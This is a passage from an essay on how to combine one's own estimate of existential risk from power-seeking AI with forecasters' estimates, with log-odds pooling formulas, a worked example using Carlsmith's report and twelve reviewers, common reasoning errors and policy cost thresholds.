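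Carlsmith had read the superforecasters' written arguments, and they hadn't moved him much. By Christensen's rule this reason deserves only partial weight, because Carlsmith was judging the arguments with the same reasoning that had led him to a higher probability. Kelly would give it more weight, because Carlsmith knew the subject well, and if the reviews contained nothing he hadn't already considered, he had less reason to suspect that the superforecasters knew something he didn't.

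Carlsmith was also unsure how far to trust their numbers without persuasive arguments, particularly on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. But he has no proven record on such questions either, so this is no reason to think his estimate is likely to be closer than theirs. The lack of a proven record makes both numbers less reliable, which is a reason for him to hold his own more loosely. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he had described his views as "rough, unstable".

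His best reason was that he had already allowed for many thoughtful people seeing less risk than he does. Suppose he independently arrived at 8%, then lowered it to 5% because he expected people like the superforecasters to say about 2%. If they actually said 1%, only the difference from the 2% he expected would be new information. Giving their opinion the same weight as before, he should move from 5% to 4.0%. If he forgot the earlier adjustment and moved the same fraction of the way from 5% to 1%, he would end up at 2.9%.

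The figures of 8% and 2% are invented, and Carlsmith has said that he allowed for other people's views only vaguely. Still, it was reasonable for him to move only a little. A reader who hasn't studied the reviews or already allowed for disagreement would have little justification for doing the same.

### A formula for moving

One way to combine an estimate with a group's is to average them on the log-odds scale:

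new log-odds = (1 − w) × own log-odds + w × pooled log-odds.

"Own" is the reader's independent impression, "pooled" is the group's combined estimate, and w is the weight on the group, from 0 (ignoring the group) to 1 (adopting its number). With a single peer, the equal-weight view suggests a w of 0.5. Kelly would allow a lower w for a reader who has in fact assessed the evidence better than the peer, and strong modesty puts w close to 1 when the group is large.

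A reader whose own estimate is 3% starts with log-odds of −1.51. The arithmetic mean of the twelve reviewers' estimates is about 17%, or log-odds of −0.69. If w is 0.5, the reader's new log-odds are −1.10, which is 7.4%. The table shows the results for other weights and for two other ways of pooling the same twelve estimates.

| Pooled estimate | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (arithmetic mean) | 4.3% | 7.4% | 12.3% |
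| 2.75% (median) | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| 1.3% (geometric mean of odds) | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

The choice of pooling rule can matter as much as the weight. With the arithmetic mean, raising the weight w from 0.2 to 0.8 roughly triples the reader's updated odds. With w fixed at 0.5, switching from the geometric mean of odds to the arithmetic mean nearly quadruples them, and the reader's estimate rises instead of falling. A reader should therefore choose the pooling rule on its merits, before seeing the result.

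### Choosing the weight

A useful starting point for w is the effective number of opinions on the list, k. If the reader's errors are typically as large as one reviewer's and unrelated to theirs, the most accurate weight is

w = k / (k + 1).

This gives a weight of 0.5 for one reviewer. Twelve fully independent reviewers would get 0.92, but if their opinions overlap so much that they count as only two independent reviewers, the weight falls to 0.67.

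Most lay readers should use a higher weight, because their own errors are probably larger. If a reader's typical error is twice a reviewer's, k in the formula becomes 4k, and two effective opinions should get a weight of 0.89. A reader who learned about AI risk from the same sources as the reviewers should also use a higher weight than the formula suggests. Changing the weight doesn't reduce the mistakes they all share, so the reader should choose it to average out the separate ones.

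Readers can test how steady their estimate is by writing it down again after a month without looking at the first answer. Someone who says 3% in May and 15% in June has little reason to defend either number. Elga treats a past self as another adviser, to be trusted according to how likely that self was to be right. If readers were equally well informed both times, they should average their two answers before considering other people's estimates.

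The earlier steps also give reasons to lower w. The reader should give little weight to numbers that come without reasons or that need a lot of guesswork to fit the question, and should drop the worst of them from the pool. w should also be lower if the reader has already studied the researchers' arguments, because the reader's own impression then includes much of what the numbers could add. The same applies if the reader knows something relevant that the researchers didn't know when they answered. A researcher's good forecasting record should raise the weight only on the premises it is relevant to.

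A reader who faces the same lack of data as the researchers is probably no more accurate than they are, so a wide spread in the researchers' estimates is not by itself a reason for readers to leave their own estimate unchanged. The spread does mean readers should expect to revise their updated estimate later, whatever w is.

Weber (2021), in *Conciliatory Views on Peer Disagreement and the Order of Evidence Acquisition*, argues that people should usually take in new evidence separately before they compare opinions, because the comparison then shows how each person interprets all of that evidence. A reader who learns of an important new AI result should first work out alone what it means, and then look for forecasters who have also seen it.

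Weber makes an exception for calculations. Suppose one person gives 3/4 to each of two unrelated claims, and another gives 1/4 to each. If they average their answers for both claims being true, they get 5/16. If they average claim by claim, they get 1/2 for each claim and therefore 1/4 for both. Weber advises settling the separate claims first and then multiplying. That works well for two sports results, but Carlsmith's premises are more closely connected, since people who are pessimistic about one tend to be pessimistic about the next. A reader should therefore try both methods and compare the results.

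### The whole procedure on one table

A hypothetical reader has followed AI news for a few years and read a summary of Carlsmith's report. Before looking at anyone else's numbers, the reader assigns probabilities to the report's six premises: 95% for timelines, 80% for incentives, 60% for alignment difficulty, 65% for high-impact failures, 12% for disempowerment and 85% for catastrophe. These multiply to 3.0%. The reader then works through the twelve reviewers' numbers.

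1. Are they evidence? The reviewers had read a detailed argument, and most of them explained their answers, so the numbers should carry some information.
2. Do they answer the same question? All twelve estimated Carlsmith's scenario by 2070, and so did the reader. A reader who had started from "5% for an AI disaster this century" would have had to answer again.
3. How many opinions are there? Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and they had all read the same report. The reader guesses that they are worth about two independent opinions, which gives a starting weight of 0.67.
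4. Do their records help? None of them has a record on catastrophes, so the reader weights them equally.
5. Where do they differ? The reader's answer on disempowerment is lower than those of ten of the twelve. On the other premises apart from timelines, the reader is within ten percentage points of the reviewers' medians.

The reviewers' answers on timelines are out of date. Replacing them with 95% and keeping the reviewers' answers on the later premises raises their median for the whole scenario from 2.75% to 9.6%. David Wallace moves from below to above both Christian Tarsney (3.5% to 6.0%) and Neel Nanda (9% to about 13%), which makes Tarsney and Nanda the two middle reviewers. These figures are the reader's reconstructions, not revisions by the reviewers.

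The reader then studies the disagreement over disempowerment, finds Leopold Aschenbrenner's case that people could contain a rogue AI somewhat more convincing than Nate Soares's doubts about warnings, and stays at 12%.

The last step is to choose w. The reader isn't a specialist, which is a reason to set w above 0.67. But the reader has now weighed the main arguments about the most important premise, and has seen several years of AI development that the reviewers hadn't. A weight of 0.5 is defensible, though rather generous to the reader. With the corrected median of 9.6%, it gives an estimate of 5.4%.

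Other reasonable choices give similar answers. Raising w to 0.8 gives 7.7%. Pooling with the geometric mean of odds, after dropping the highest and lowest reviewers, gives a little under 4%. Moving halfway on the disempowerment premise alone raises the reader's probability for that premise from 12% to 30%, and for the whole scenario to 7.5%. The reader can reasonably settle on about 6%, double the original impression, and note that these choices give results from about 4% to 8%.

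Correcting the old timelines answers changed the result more than most of the finer choices did. With the original median of 2.75%, the reader would have ended at 2.9% and concluded that the reviewers' numbers made no difference.

### Common errors

A reader can easily count the same opinions twice. Someone who has moved from 3% to 5.4% might see the same table a month later, treat 5.4% as an independent impression, and again move half way to 9.6%. That would raise the estimate to 7.2%, and a third round would raise it to 8.3%, although the reader has learned nothing new. An estimate that drifts towards the published figures without new evidence or arguments is the sign of this error. A reader can prevent it by keeping a dated note of the original impression.

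Other readers pick a researcher they like and call it deference. They usually decide whom to trust after seeing the estimates, and they would no longer find their reasons convincing if the estimates changed. Someone who relies on Garfinkel because he is careful can ask whether he would still seem careful if he had said 40%. Two other good tests are deciding how much weight to give each researcher without looking at the estimates, and asking a friend with the opposite view to decide.

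A third error is to move one's estimate again each time the same researcher's view is repeated. Suppose a reader at 3% gives a weight of 0.2 to a researcher who says 30%, and moves to 5.0%. Two newspapers then quote the same researcher, and the reader applies the same rule each time, ending at 10%. People who make this mistake tend to say they "keep hearing" the view they now hold. If they wrote down where each number came from, they would see that several came from the same person.

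People also present a number as their own when it partly reflects other people's estimates. The reader in the worked example might tell a colleague "I think it's 6%", and the colleague might then count the twelve reviewers a second time. A sign of this mistake is that someone can't say which premises lead to their number, or that their premises lead to a different one. It is better to say "3% on my own reading, about 6% after counting the reviewers". In the discussion of *Independent impressions*, one commenter suggested that people whose main contribution is sharing opinions should partly ignore what others believe and concentrate on how things work. This would make their own beliefs less useful for making decisions but their opinions more useful to everyone else.

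### When the remaining range matters

The reader should normally act on the all-things-considered figure, which is 6% in the worked example. Another commenter on *Independent impressions* argued for an exception when people choose what to research. If everyone in a field acts on the same blended view, they may all work on the most popular scenario and neglect the rest, whereas people who follow their own impressions will spread out. The post's author replied that people have different skills, and that a group can deliberately divide its work among several scenarios while sharing a view of how likely each one is. That seems the better solution where people can coordinate, but many researchers work alone.

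Whether the difference between 4% and 8% deserves more work depends on the decision. Christensen describes two doctors with a gravely ill patient and two possible diagnoses, each with its own treatment. One doctor gives the first diagnosis 65%, and the other gives it 35%. The treatment for the first diagnosis is excruciating, but at 65% it is worth the pain because it is much more likely than the other to save the patient. If the doctors split the difference, the first doctor moves 15 percentage points, to 50%. The two treatments are then about equally likely to work, so the doctor should choose the other one if it is painless.

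The same test works for AI policy. Suppose a government values preventing the catastrophe at $100 trillion and is considering a measure that would halve its probability. If that probability is p, the measure is worth p × $50 trillion. At a cost of $100 billion, the measure is worth adopting if the probability is above 0.2%, so a reader who is unsure whether it is 4% or 8% can support the measure without refining the estimate. At a cost of $10 trillion, the threshold is 20%, and the same reader can reject it. At a cost of $2.5 trillion, the threshold is 5%, which falls inside the reader's range. The reader has reason to revisit the disempowerment premise, find more independent forecasters, or look for a cheaper measure only in this last case.
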